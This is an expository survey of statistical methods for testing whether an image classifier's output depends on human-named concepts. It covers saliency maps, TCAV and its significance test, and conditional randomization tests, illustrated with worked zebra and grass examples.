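# Sequential hypothesis testing for concept-level explanations of image classifiers

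## The question and the basic terms

Sequential concept testing is a statistical method for checking whether an image classifier's output depends on something that people can name, such as stripes or water. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a high score for the class "zebra", and an auditor wants to know whether the score depends on the stripes or on the grass under the animal. Stripes would be reassuring, but grass would be a worry because the classifier may then miss a zebra in a stable and report one in an empty meadow.

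Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used the zebra example in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) to show how one might measure a prediction's sensitivity to stripes. Teneggi and Sulam applied betting-based tests to concepts of this kind in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting* (2024), and zebra is one of the ten animal classes they tested. The earlier version of their paper, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), lists the twenty concepts they used for zebras, including "stripes" and "hooves" but also "tusks" and "coastal", which ought not to matter. "Grass" is not on the list, but here it stands for any part of the background that tends to appear with the animal.

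Teneggi and Sulam motivate their work with a medical example. A radiologist who uses a model to judge lung nodules wants to know whether a nodule's size and spiky outline affected the model's output, but can't tell from a map of influential pixels. Importance numbers for named concepts are closer to what the radiologist needs, but if "size" gets a higher number than "outline", the difference may be only noise.

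### From image to score

These classifiers compute a score in two steps. An encoder f turns the image x into a list of d numbers, the embedding h = f(x). A head g then turns the embedding into one score per class, and ŷ = g(h) is the score for the class being audited, here "zebra". The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a widely used encoder, has d = 768.

The auditor leaves both parts of the classifier unchanged. A popular alternative trains a second, simpler model on the concepts and explains that model instead, so the explanation may fit the second model better than the original. Teneggi and Sulam test the original classifier. Its head may be nonlinear or even random, and they assume nothing about its accuracy. Because the head receives only the embedding h, stripes can influence the zebra score only through h, so the auditor looks for stripes there.

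### Concepts as directions

A concept is a property of an image that a person can name. The user of the test chooses the concept, so a physician and a regulator could audit the same medical model using concepts from their own vocabularies.

To find out how much "stripes" an embedding contains, one needs a concept vector c, a direction in embedding space that stands for stripes. The concept score is the inner product z = ⟨c, h⟩: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Take a toy embedding with three entries instead of 768, h = (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), and let the concept vectors be (0.6, 0.8, 0) for stripes and (0, −0.6, 0.8) for grass. Then

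- stripes: 0.6 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 0.64 + 0 × 0.60 = 0.80
- grass: 0 × 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.60 ≈ 0.10

All of these vectors have length 1, so the inner product equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and concept scores lie between −1 and 1. To the extent that these two directions represent stripes and grass, the toy photograph contains a lot of stripes and almost no grass. A score of 0.80 does not mean that there is an 80% probability that the photograph shows stripes, or that stripes cover 80% of the picture.

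Kim and colleagues learned the direction for a concept from pictures. For stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal vectors for the two sets, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the direction. This works for any concept that can be illustrated, but the user needs to find example pictures.

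A vision-language model makes them unnecessary. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors in the same space. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the best-known one, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs that they collected from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for all the mismatched combinations in the batch. After training, a user can get a concept vector by running the text encoder once on a word such as "stripes".

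The text encoder can also supply the head. Radford and colleagues embed a sentence such as "A photo of a zebra." for each class and use the resulting vectors as the weights of a linear classifier, without any labelled photographs of zebras. *Generative Models* (2026) also describes the class texts as fixed classification weights. If the zebra sentence in the toy example has the vector (0.80, 0.48, 0.36), the zebra score is its inner product with h, which is 0.384 + 0.307 + 0.216, or about 0.91. (CLIP then rescales the scores of all classes and converts them into probabilities.) So in this common set-up, the zebra score and the stripes score are both inner products with h.

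Words are a convenient but imprecise way to specify concepts. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that putting the class name into a sentence about a photo improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%. Similarly, when an auditor types "stripes", the resulting vector may represent the bands on an animal's coat, pinstriped cloth, or some mixture. Teneggi and Sulam concede that the model's embedding space is not guaranteed to represent the user's concept well.

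### Independence, and independence given something else

Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other. The difference is easiest to see in a table of counts. In an example with invented numbers, the auditor sorts 200 photographs by whether their stripes and grass scores are high ("yes") or low ("no"), then counts the high zebra scores in each group.

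| Stripes | Grass | Photographs | High zebra score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| yes | no | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| no | yes | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| no | no | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Of the 100 photographs with grass, 74 have a high zebra score, compared with 26 of the 100 without grass, so the zebra score depends quite strongly on grass. Among striped photographs, however, the share with a high score is 90% with or without grass, and among unstriped ones it is 10% either way. The zebra score and grass are therefore independent given stripes. The gap between 74 and 26 arises only because most of the striped animals in this collection happen to stand on grass. The zebra score still depends on stripes given grass, since the share is 90% with stripes and 10% without them whether or not there is grass.

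Conditional independence and ordinary independence do not imply each other. Suppose a classifier gives a high zebra score exactly when stripes and grass are both present or both absent, and all four combinations are equally common in the image collection. Grass alone then carries no information about the score, but once we know whether stripes are present, grass determines the score. Teneggi and Sulam call conditional independence the stronger condition, and in their experiments they detected conditional dependence less often than ordinary dependence, but the definitions do not make one condition stronger than the other.

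The auditor cannot tell from the vectors alone whether an output depends on a concept, because the answer also depends on the population of images. In the toy example, the zebra and grass vectors are at right angles, because their inner product is 0 − 0.288 + 0.288 = 0. Teneggi and Sulam prove that in three or more dimensions this does not guarantee that the two scores are independent. One reason is that every embedding has length 1, so a high score for one concept limits the score for the other. If a photograph's zebra score is 0.99, its grass score must lie between −0.14 and 0.14, whereas a zebra score of 0.50 allows a grass score between −0.87 and 0.87. The zebra score therefore carries information about the grass score when the embeddings are spread evenly over all directions. Teneggi and Sulam also construct a case in which the two scores are independent although the vectors are not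 at right angles.

### Three questions in one

The question "Do the stripes matter for the zebra score?" can mean at least three things, and an auditor who does not specify which one may get a correct answer to a question they did not mean to ask.

The simplest reading of the question is whether the zebra score varies with the concept across a population of images. In the table, it varies with both stripes and grass. This may be enough for an auditor who wants a first list of concepts to investigate, but the list will include anything that regularly appears with zebras.

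On a stricter reading, a concept is important only if the score still varies with it once the other concepts under test are known. In the zebra case, stripes are still important by this standard, but grass is not. In Teneggi and Sulam's example, the score for "dog" may depend on "stick" over many photographs and yet be independent of it given "tail" and "paws". The answer always depends on which other concepts are on the list. If the auditor in the zebra case had left "stripes" off the list, grass would have come out as important, even with no error in the statistics.

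Both readings concern populations, but a patient with a scan, or the auditor with that first photograph, may care about only one image. For a single image, the idea is to hold some of its concept scores fixed and see what fixing one more adds. The toy photograph has a stripes score of 0.80 and a grass score of 0.10. If zebra scores have the same distribution among embeddings with that stripes score as among embeddings with both scores, the amount of grass in this photograph makes no difference, given its stripes. The answer for one image can differ from the answer for its class. In one of Teneggi and Sulam's experiments, "fishing" mattered for a photograph of an English springer, a breed of dog, standing in water, though they suggest that it may not matter for English springers in general.

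All three readings are about the classifier's output, not about zebras. If the zebra score does not vary with stripes, it does not matter that real zebras have them.

### Deciding from a limited number of photographs

The auditor never sees the whole population. Any sample will show some gap in the classifier's output between photographs with and without grass, if only by chance, and a hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

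The null hypothesis is the claim that the auditor tries to refute, here that the zebra score does not depend on the concept. Each of the three readings has its own null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false alarm, or Type I error, and the false alarm rate is the probability of doing so. The auditor chooses a ceiling for this rate in advance, called the level α, often 0.05. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. A test that never rejects has a false alarm rate of zero but also no power, so a failure to reject shows little unless the test's power is known.

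The classical way to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below α uses the p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The auditor collects all the data, computes the p-value and rejects the null hypothesis if it is at most α. Suppose the auditor has ten photographs, five with grass and five without. Five of the ten have a high zebra score, and four of those five show grass. If grass were irrelevant, every way of distributing five high scores over ten photographs would be equally likely. There are 252 such ways, and 52 of them are at least this uneven in either direction. The p-value is 52/252, or about 0.21, so the auditor cannot reject at α = 0.05. With five high scores among ten photographs, the auditor could have rejected only if all five were in the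 same group.

A p-value depends on both the strength of a dependence and the number of images tested. For the 200 photographs in the table, the p-value for grass is below one in a billion, even though the gap of 74% against 26% is narrower than the 80% against 20% in the sample of ten. Teneggi and Sulam object to using p-values to say which of two concepts matters more because p-values do not measure the size of an effect.

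A sequential test takes the photographs one at a time and can stop as soon as there is enough evidence. A strong dependence therefore tends to take few images to detect, and the number needed can be used to rank concepts. In Teneggi and Sulam's tests, the evidence is the wealth of an imaginary bettor who starts with 1 and bets part of the current wealth against the null hypothesis in every round. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains the betting approach in plain words.

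## Saliency maps and concept vectors (2013–2022)

Long before Teneggi and Sulam used betting to explain image classifiers, researchers used saliency maps, which mark pixels, and concept vectors, which let an auditor ask directly about a concept such as "stripes". Most of these methods produce an importance score without a false alarm rate. One of them includes a significance test, but it doesn't test for dependence.

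### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

A saliency map is a picture that marks the pixels to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. In the simplest version, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman described in 2013, the user runs a photograph x through the network, picks the score S(x) for one class, and computes the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel value:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives. They form an image the same size as the photograph, in which a large value at a pixel means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot.

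The derivatives in a saliency map describe only the effect of small changes to a pixel. Suppose a score depends on one pixel value v as min(v, 1), and v is 3. The derivative is zero, yet lowering v to 0 would reduce the score from 1 to 0. Several variants try to fix this. "Gradient times input" multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Integrated gradients averages the derivatives along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Guided backpropagation instead aims for a cleaner picture by discarding negative values on the way back through the network's ReLU units (units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise).

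Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, works on regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid A^k records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM first averages the derivative of the class score over the Z cells of each grid, then adds up the grids with these averages as weights, and finally sets negative totals to zero:

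α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

For example, if a 2×2 grid with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) has weight 0.5, and another with rows (0, 3) and (0, 1) has weight −0.2, their weighted sum has rows (1.0, −0.6) and (0.5, −0.2). The map keeps only the positive values, so it shows 1.0 and 0.5 on the left and nothing on the right.

A gradient map indicates how small changes to the pixels of one photograph would affect the classifier's score, and Grad-CAM indicates where the patterns that raise the score are. If either map highlights a zebra's flank, an auditor still can't tell whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered.

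Kim and colleagues measured how much people learn from saliency maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and in some training sets they replaced a share of the captions with random words. They used each network's accuracy on photographs without captions as a rough measure of whether it relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were to each. They correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

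### Randomizing the network

A saliency map can look convincing and have little to do with the network. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image, outlines a bird without using a network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps look strikingly like an edge detector's output. The paper proposed two checks that destroy what a network has learned and compare the maps before and after.

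"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) describes two checks. The first replaces trained weights with random numbers, either block by block from the output down until no learned weights remain, or in a single layer while leaving the rest alone. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network does no better than guessing. If a saliency map looks the same for the original network and for a randomized network or one trained on shuffled labels, it can't explain anything the original learned from its data.

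Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check in 17 stages on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. They ran both checks on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the entries, and by measures of visual similarity such as the structural similarity index (SSIM).

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as the network's weights became random, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM did not. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, whether the maps changed depended on the measure. The bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of weights were random, but the rank correlation with the original map, computed on signed values, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so the outline remains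 visible even when the gradients are noise.

They also worked out why edges appear so readily. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. Pixels in uniform areas share one activation pattern and get the same value, so edges stand out because their pattern differs, even if the filter is random.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the sanity check's outcome depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, each image combined two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. For a network fine-tuned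 to about 77% accuracy, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, whereas for a random network it highlighted both photographs. Guided backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one. Their evidence is a set of example maps, which show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does so.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the scoring. SSIM includes the covariance between corresponding patches of the two maps. Two unrelated maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, so they get nearly the best possible score in a check that rewards change. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why gradient maps did well. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred parts of the photographs and measured how the output changed,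 guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient.

They also questioned whether randomization disrupts a network as thoroughly as it seems to. After they randomized one layer of ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past each layer, the class scores were still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

Both sides accept that a useful map must depend on the network. Given these replies, a bad result on one task is a reason for suspicion, but a good result is weak evidence because noise can also produce good results. Statistical randomization tests inspired the checks, but the checks have no false alarm rate because nobody has set a similarity threshold with a known probability of error. They are still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization for a new transformer model and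 infers that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Binder and colleagues' argument about noise also applies to that inference.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues explained classifiers in terms of concepts instead of pixels. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), works at any layer of a network. The layers up to that point form the encoder f, and the rest form the head g, which here outputs the zebra score before it is converted into a probability.

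In the first two steps, the user fits the linear separator between concept and random photographs and takes its perpendicular as the concept vector c, which has length 1 and points towards the concept side. The third step takes each zebra photograph x and computes how fast the zebra score rises as its embedding moves in the direction c:

S_c(x) = lim_{ε→0} [g(f(x) + εc) − g(f(x))] / ε = ∇g(f(x)) · c

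This is a directional derivative. A gradient map has one derivative per pixel, and here there is one per concept. The last step counts the share of zebra photographs for which it is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S_c(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

In the toy example of the previous section, the head multiplied the embedding by the zebra vector (0.80, 0.48, 0.36), so the gradient is that vector for every photograph. With a linear head like this one, the directional derivative along a concept vector is also the same for every photograph, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. For the stripes vector (0.6, 0.8, 0), the derivative is 0.48 + 0.384 = 0.864, which is positive, so the score is 1. For the grass vector, the derivative is exactly 0, which is not positive, so the score is 0. Tilting the grass vector very slightly towards the zebra vector would change the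 score to 1.

The heads that Kim and colleagues studied were deeper and gave intermediate scores. In two standard ImageNet networks, "striped" was scored as important for zebras and "red" for fire engines, and "female" as highly relevant to aprons. In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions, which the saliency maps had failed to convey to people. Kim and colleagues also examined a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm, which doctors associate with grade 2, had a high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. After seeing this result, a doctor wanted to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight.

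### What the TCAV significance test tests

A linear separator yields a direction for any two piles of pictures, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the separator many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They then run a two-sided t-test on the resulting TCAV scores. The null hypothesis is

H₀: E_N[TCAV] = 0.5

where the expectation runs over batches N of random photographs, while the concept photographs, the zebra photographs and the network stay the same. They accept a concept as related to the class if the p-value is below α/2, the halving being a correction for two hypotheses. In their experiments the test filtered out some vectors for "dotted" that had received high scores for zebras.

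This null hypothesis does not mention whether the zebra score and the stripes score vary together across photographs. The two can be independent even when the TCAV score is as high as possible. Suppose embeddings have two entries, the zebra score is the first entry, and the stripes vector is (0.6, 0.8). Four kinds of photograph are equally common:

| Embedding | Zebra score | Stripes score |
|---|---|---|
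| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

Half of the photographs with stripes and half of those without have a zebra score of 1, so the output is independent of the concept. The directional derivative is still 0.6 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. Small changes in the learned vector don't change this score, so all 500 runs give 1 and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. The derivative describes a hypothetical step in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which would lead from any of the four embeddings to a point where there are no photographs.

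A meaningless concept can also pass the test. Suppose the head is linear and the concept vector is the average embedding of the concept photographs minus that of the random ones, a common shortcut. Suppose also that the concept photographs are themselves chosen at random. In each run the TCAV score is 1 if the concept set has a higher average class score than the new random batch, and 0 otherwise. The concept set's average will by chance lie a little above or below the population's, and it stays there for all 500 runs. If the sets are of equal size and their averages follow a normal distribution, the expected TCAV score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At α = 0.05 the test rejects when the mean of the 500 scores is more than about 0.05 away from 0.5, which happens roughly 90% of the time, and more often with more runs. The null hypothesis that the expected score is 0.5 really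 is false for most such sets, but rejecting it doesn't tell the auditor whether the concept means anything. Drawing new concept photographs for each run as well would solve this problem, but good ones are much harder to find than random ones.

A variant in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) averages the derivatives instead of counting their signs, and compares the average for concept images with the average for random images. The random-image average is a better benchmark than a fixed 0.5, but rejecting the null hypothesis still only shows a difference in average derivatives.

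Failing to reject the null hypothesis is no safer a basis for a conclusion than rejecting it. In the toy example, learned grass vectors would lean towards the zebra vector in about half of the runs and away from it in the others. The average TCAV score would therefore be close to 0.5, even though a right angle between two vectors does not make the scores independent.

### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

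A concept bottleneck model makes its predictions from concept scores alone. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed how to build one from an existing network without retraining it. The user computes the scores z₁, …, z_m of m concepts for every training image and fits a linear model to the labels:

ỹ = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_m z_m

Here, "sparse" means that a penalty on the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, leaving a short list of concepts.

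Teneggi and Sulam note that in a linear model, the output is independent of concept j given the other concepts exactly when β_j = 0, as long as the other concepts don't already determine z_j. But this output is ỹ, the new model's output, and the fit doesn't use the original classifier's head g.

Suppose a classifier's head ignores stripes and uses only grass. If the embeddings also contain information about stripes, a linear model trained on the true labels will give "stripes" a large weight, because zebras have stripes. An auditor who took that weight to describe the classifier would be falsely reassured. The opposite error can occur even if one fits the linear model to the classifier's own outputs. The classifier in the earlier example gives a high zebra score when stripes and grass are both present or both absent. The best linear fit to its outputs gives both concepts zero weight, although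 together they determine the score.

None of this is a defect if someone intends to use the bottleneck model in place of the original, because its weights then describe the model in use. According to Teneggi and Sulam, however, this replacement typically loses some performance.

### How stable the results are

The outcome of TCAV depends on which random photographs the user draws. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) treat the concept photographs as fixed and prove that the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N as the number N of random photographs grows. Experiments with image, text, tabular and vision-language models, with N between 10 and 300, agreed with this result.

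The variance of the directional derivative for a single photograph falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline photographs, whose derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can flip the derivative's sign, and the score counts only signs. They warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They recommend dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores, since the variance then falls in proportion to the number of runs. Averaging steadies the score for one set of concept photographs, but it does not show what score another set of striped things would have given, which is what the random-pile example above depends on.

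*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) changes the score instead. It replaces each photograph's contribution of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS), where S is the directional derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and α controls how sharply the contribution switches from 0 to 1 (this α is not a significance level). A derivative near zero then contributes about 0.5. In the paper's model, which assumes normally distributed derivatives, one choice of α gives the same average score as the multi-run method with roughly a third less variance, using only one concept vector learned from all the photographs.

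Another choice turns the vote into the probability that the true derivative is positive. For a concept with no influence, this probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, no matter how many photographs the user collects. This is correct behaviour for a probability of this kind, but it means that a single value of 0.9 is not strong evidence that a concept is important.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept activation vectors* that, for vectors computed from averages, the expected vector is the average embedding of the concept images minus that of the non-concept images. A different kind of non-concept image therefore gives a different vector, even with unlimited data. Schnoor and colleagues also manipulated a concept vector to push the derivatives for three classes towards signs they had chosen, in a network trained on small photographs. This worst case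 shows how much the derivatives can depend on the choice of vector.

The choice of layer also affects the explanation. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives conditions under which the vectors for one concept in two layers are inconsistent, so that the explanations can conflict. It also reports that a vector may depend on where in the image the concept appears. A concept vector from a text encoder doesn't vary with a random choice of photographs, because the same word always gives the same vector, but this doesn't guarantee that the vector represents the concept.

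The table lists what each method measures and which error guarantee, if any, comes with it.

| Method | What it measures | Unit | Error guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel of one photograph | Change in score per unit change in pixel value | None |
| Grad-CAM | Where patterns that raise the class score appear in one photograph | Relative weight per cell of a coarse grid, zero or more | None |
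| TCAV score | How often a small step along the concept vector raises the class score | Share of the class's photographs, 0 to 1 | None |
| TCAV significance test | Whether the average TCAV score over random batches differs from 0.5 | p-value | Approximate false alarm rate for that null hypothesis; none for independence of output and concept |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | Weight of a concept in a new linear model | Change in the new model's output per unit of concept score | None |

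## Randomization tests on a fixed sample (2018–2023)

Statisticians had developed a test for studying data. It limits how often an irrelevant feature is mistaken for an important one, which the importance scores in the previous section do not do. From 2019 on, researchers adapted the test to explain single predictions.

### The conditional randomization test

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, wanted to find the few variables, out of possibly thousands, on which an outcome depends, such as the genetic variants that matter for Crohn's disease. They start from n independent observations of an outcome Y and variables X₁, …, X_p. The null hypothesis for variable j is

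H₀: Y is independent of X_j given X_{−j}

where X_{−j} stands for all the variables except X_j. The usual approach is to fit a regression and use the p-value of the variable's coefficient, but these p-values can be badly wrong. In simulations with 500 observations and 200 variables, logistic regression gave a variable with no effect a p-value of 0.05 or less in 17% to 19% of cases, instead of 5%.

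Their conditional randomization test works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how strongly X_j and Y are related, and compute it from the data.
2. In every observation, replace X_j with a random draw from its distribution given that observation's other variables, without looking at Y. Leave everything else unchanged and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat the second step K times, which gives T⁽¹⁾, …, T⁽ᴷ⁾.
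4. Compute p = (1 + number of redraws with T⁽ᵏ⁾ ≥ T) / (K + 1).

In the 200 photographs from the first section, the zebra score depended on grass overall but not once the stripes were known. Let T be the number of photographs with both grass and a high zebra score, which is 74, and let K = 99 be the number of redraws. Suppose the auditor knows that 80% of striped photographs in the population show grass, against 20% of unstriped ones. In each redraw, a computer replaces the real grass labels with new ones drawn with these probabilities. Of the 100 photographs with a high zebra score, 90 are striped and 10 are not, so T averages 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 across redraws, with a standard deviation of 4. The real count is typical. If 54 of the 99 redraws reach 74 or more, the p-value is 55/100, and the auditor doesn't reject the null hypothesis.

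An ordinary permutation test would shuffle the grass labels over all 200 photographs regardless of stripes. The average count would be 50, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and almost certainly none of the 99 shuffles would reach 74, giving a p-value of 1/100. The test would correctly reject ordinary independence, which is a different null hypothesis.

The auditor can also test stripes given grass. Ninety photographs have both stripes and a high zebra score. Redrawing the stripes given grass produces 64.4 such photographs on average, again with a standard deviation of 4. No redraw is likely to reach 90, so the p-value is again 1/100.

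### Why the p-value is valid

If the null hypothesis is true, the outcome Y carries no information about X_j beyond what is in X_{−j}, so the distribution of X_j given X_{−j} and Y is the same as its distribution given X_{−j} alone. The redraws come from this distribution. Given Y and X_{−j}, the real column of data and the K redrawn columns are therefore K + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and the statistics T, T⁽¹⁾, …, T⁽ᴷ⁾ are also independent and identically distributed.

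These K + 1 numbers are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the real statistic is as likely to be the largest as the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. The p-value is its rank from the top divided by K + 1. With K = 99, the p-value is at most 0.05 exactly when the real statistic is among the top five of 100, and this has probability 5/100. In general,

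P(p ≤ α) = ⌊α(K + 1)⌋ / (K + 1) ≤ α

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. A tied redraw counts as "at least as extreme", so ties can only make the p-value larger.

The formula needs the added 1s. Without them, an auditor with 99 redraws and α = 0.005 would reject whenever no redraw reached the real statistic. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 1/100, twice the chosen level.

The proof puts no condition on T, on the number of observations, or on how Y depends on the variables. A badly chosen statistic reduces power but doesn't raise the false alarm rate. The proof does require the redraws to come from the true distribution of X_j given X_{−j}, and if the assumed distribution is wrong, the false alarm rate can exceed α. This requirement is called the model-X assumption because the user models the variables X and assumes nothing about Y given X, whereas classical regression does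 the reverse. Candès and colleagues say that their approach still requires knowledge, but of X rather than of how Y depends on X. They consider the assumption reasonable when an experimenter controls the variables, when observations without outcomes are plentiful, or when scientists understand the variables better than the outcome.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test can do without such knowledge. Suppose X, Y and Z have a continuous joint distribution, and fix any sample size and any level α. If a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z has a false alarm rate of at most α for every distribution in which they are, then its power is at most α for every distribution in which they are not. The test is therefore no more powerful than rejecting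 at random with probability α. This remains true even if all three variables are restricted to a bounded range.

A thought experiment makes the result plausible. Suppose the zebra score depends on the grass score even when the stripes score is known. Now replace the digits after the tenth decimal place of each photograph's stripes score with the digits of its grass score. In this altered population, the stripes score determines the grass score, so grass adds no information about the zebra score once stripes are known, and the null hypothesis is true. Yet no score has changed by more than one ten-billionth. A test that often detects the dependence in the original population will reject about as often in some altered population of this kind, where every rejection is a false alarm. The auditor could check for this particular encoding, but there are infinitely many others.

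Shuffling one variable gives a valid test of ordinary independence for every distribution. It also gives a valid test of conditional independence when the conditioning variable takes only a few values. For example, if stripes are either present or absent, the auditor can shuffle the grass labels among the striped photographs and separately among the unstriped ones. With continuous concept scores, however, almost no two photographs have the same stripes score, so there are no groups to shuffle within.

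Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable when the distribution of X given Z is known, as the model-X assumption requires. In the thought experiment, an auditor who knew how grass scores vary at each stripes score could rule out the altered populations. They also propose a test that relies on a different assumption. It predicts X from Z and Y from Z by regression, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Its false alarm rate approaches α in large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The user doesn't need to know the whole conditional distribution but must trust the two regressions. Statisticians continue to look for weaker assumptions, for example in *Multivariate conditional randomisation tests with unknown covariate parameters* (2025).

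### From data to a single prediction

To explain a classifier, one might put its output in place of Y and run the conditional randomization test on the pixels. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, explain why this fails. Let F(x) be the classifier's output for image x, with encoder and head taken together. F is a fixed function of all the pixels, and in a neural network a change to any pixel changes the output, if only in a distant decimal place. The null hypothesis is therefore false for every pixel, and rejecting it is uninformative. (This objection doesn't carry over to twenty concept scores, because they do not determine an embedding of 768 numbers.)

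Burns and colleagues instead compare the real output with the outputs for images in which a plausible filler replaces one region. For a region S of image x, let x̃ be the same image after a generative model has painted over S, using only the surrounding pixels as a guide. Their null hypothesis is

H₀: T(F(x)) is stochastically no larger than T(F(x̃))

where T can be the class score itself. "Stochastically no larger" means that, for every threshold, the probability of exceeding it is no higher for the real image than for the painted-over one.

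Their Interpretability Randomization Test paints over each region K times and uses the same p-value formula as before. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of findings that are false.

Under this null hypothesis, a region's importance depends on what the generative model fills in when the region is removed. The test detects only content that raises the score above the level expected from the rest of the image. For example, if the generative model is given a zebra's head and legs and paints stripes back onto the missing flank, the zebra score will hardly fall. The test will then not find the flank important, even if the classifier relies heavily on stripes.

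Because thousands of fillers per region are too expensive for photographs, Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test, which uses only one. For each region it computes the drop in score, d = T(F(x)) − T(F(x̃)). If the region is unimportant and its filler follows the right distribution, d is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative drops indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. The test picks the smallest threshold d* for which

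(1 + number of regions with d ≤ −d*) / (number of regions with d ≥ d*) ≤ α

and selects the regions with d ≥ d*. For example, ten drops above the threshold and one below its negative give (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, which is just good enough for α = 0.2.

In simulations with a target false discovery rate of 0.2, the two tests had actual rates between 0 and 0.212. Their power varied much more. The randomization test found 98% of the important features when the model was a neural network with independent inputs, but essentially none when the model was a sum of threshold rules with correlated inputs.

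Burns and colleagues then applied the one-shot test to Inception v3 and 50 ImageNet photographs, on which they had drawn 222 boxes by hand. The test selected 72 of the boxes. In a photograph of two impalas, it selected only the animal on the right. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, selected only the one on the left. Painting over the right-hand impala sharply reduced the probability of "impala", but painting over the other made almost no difference.

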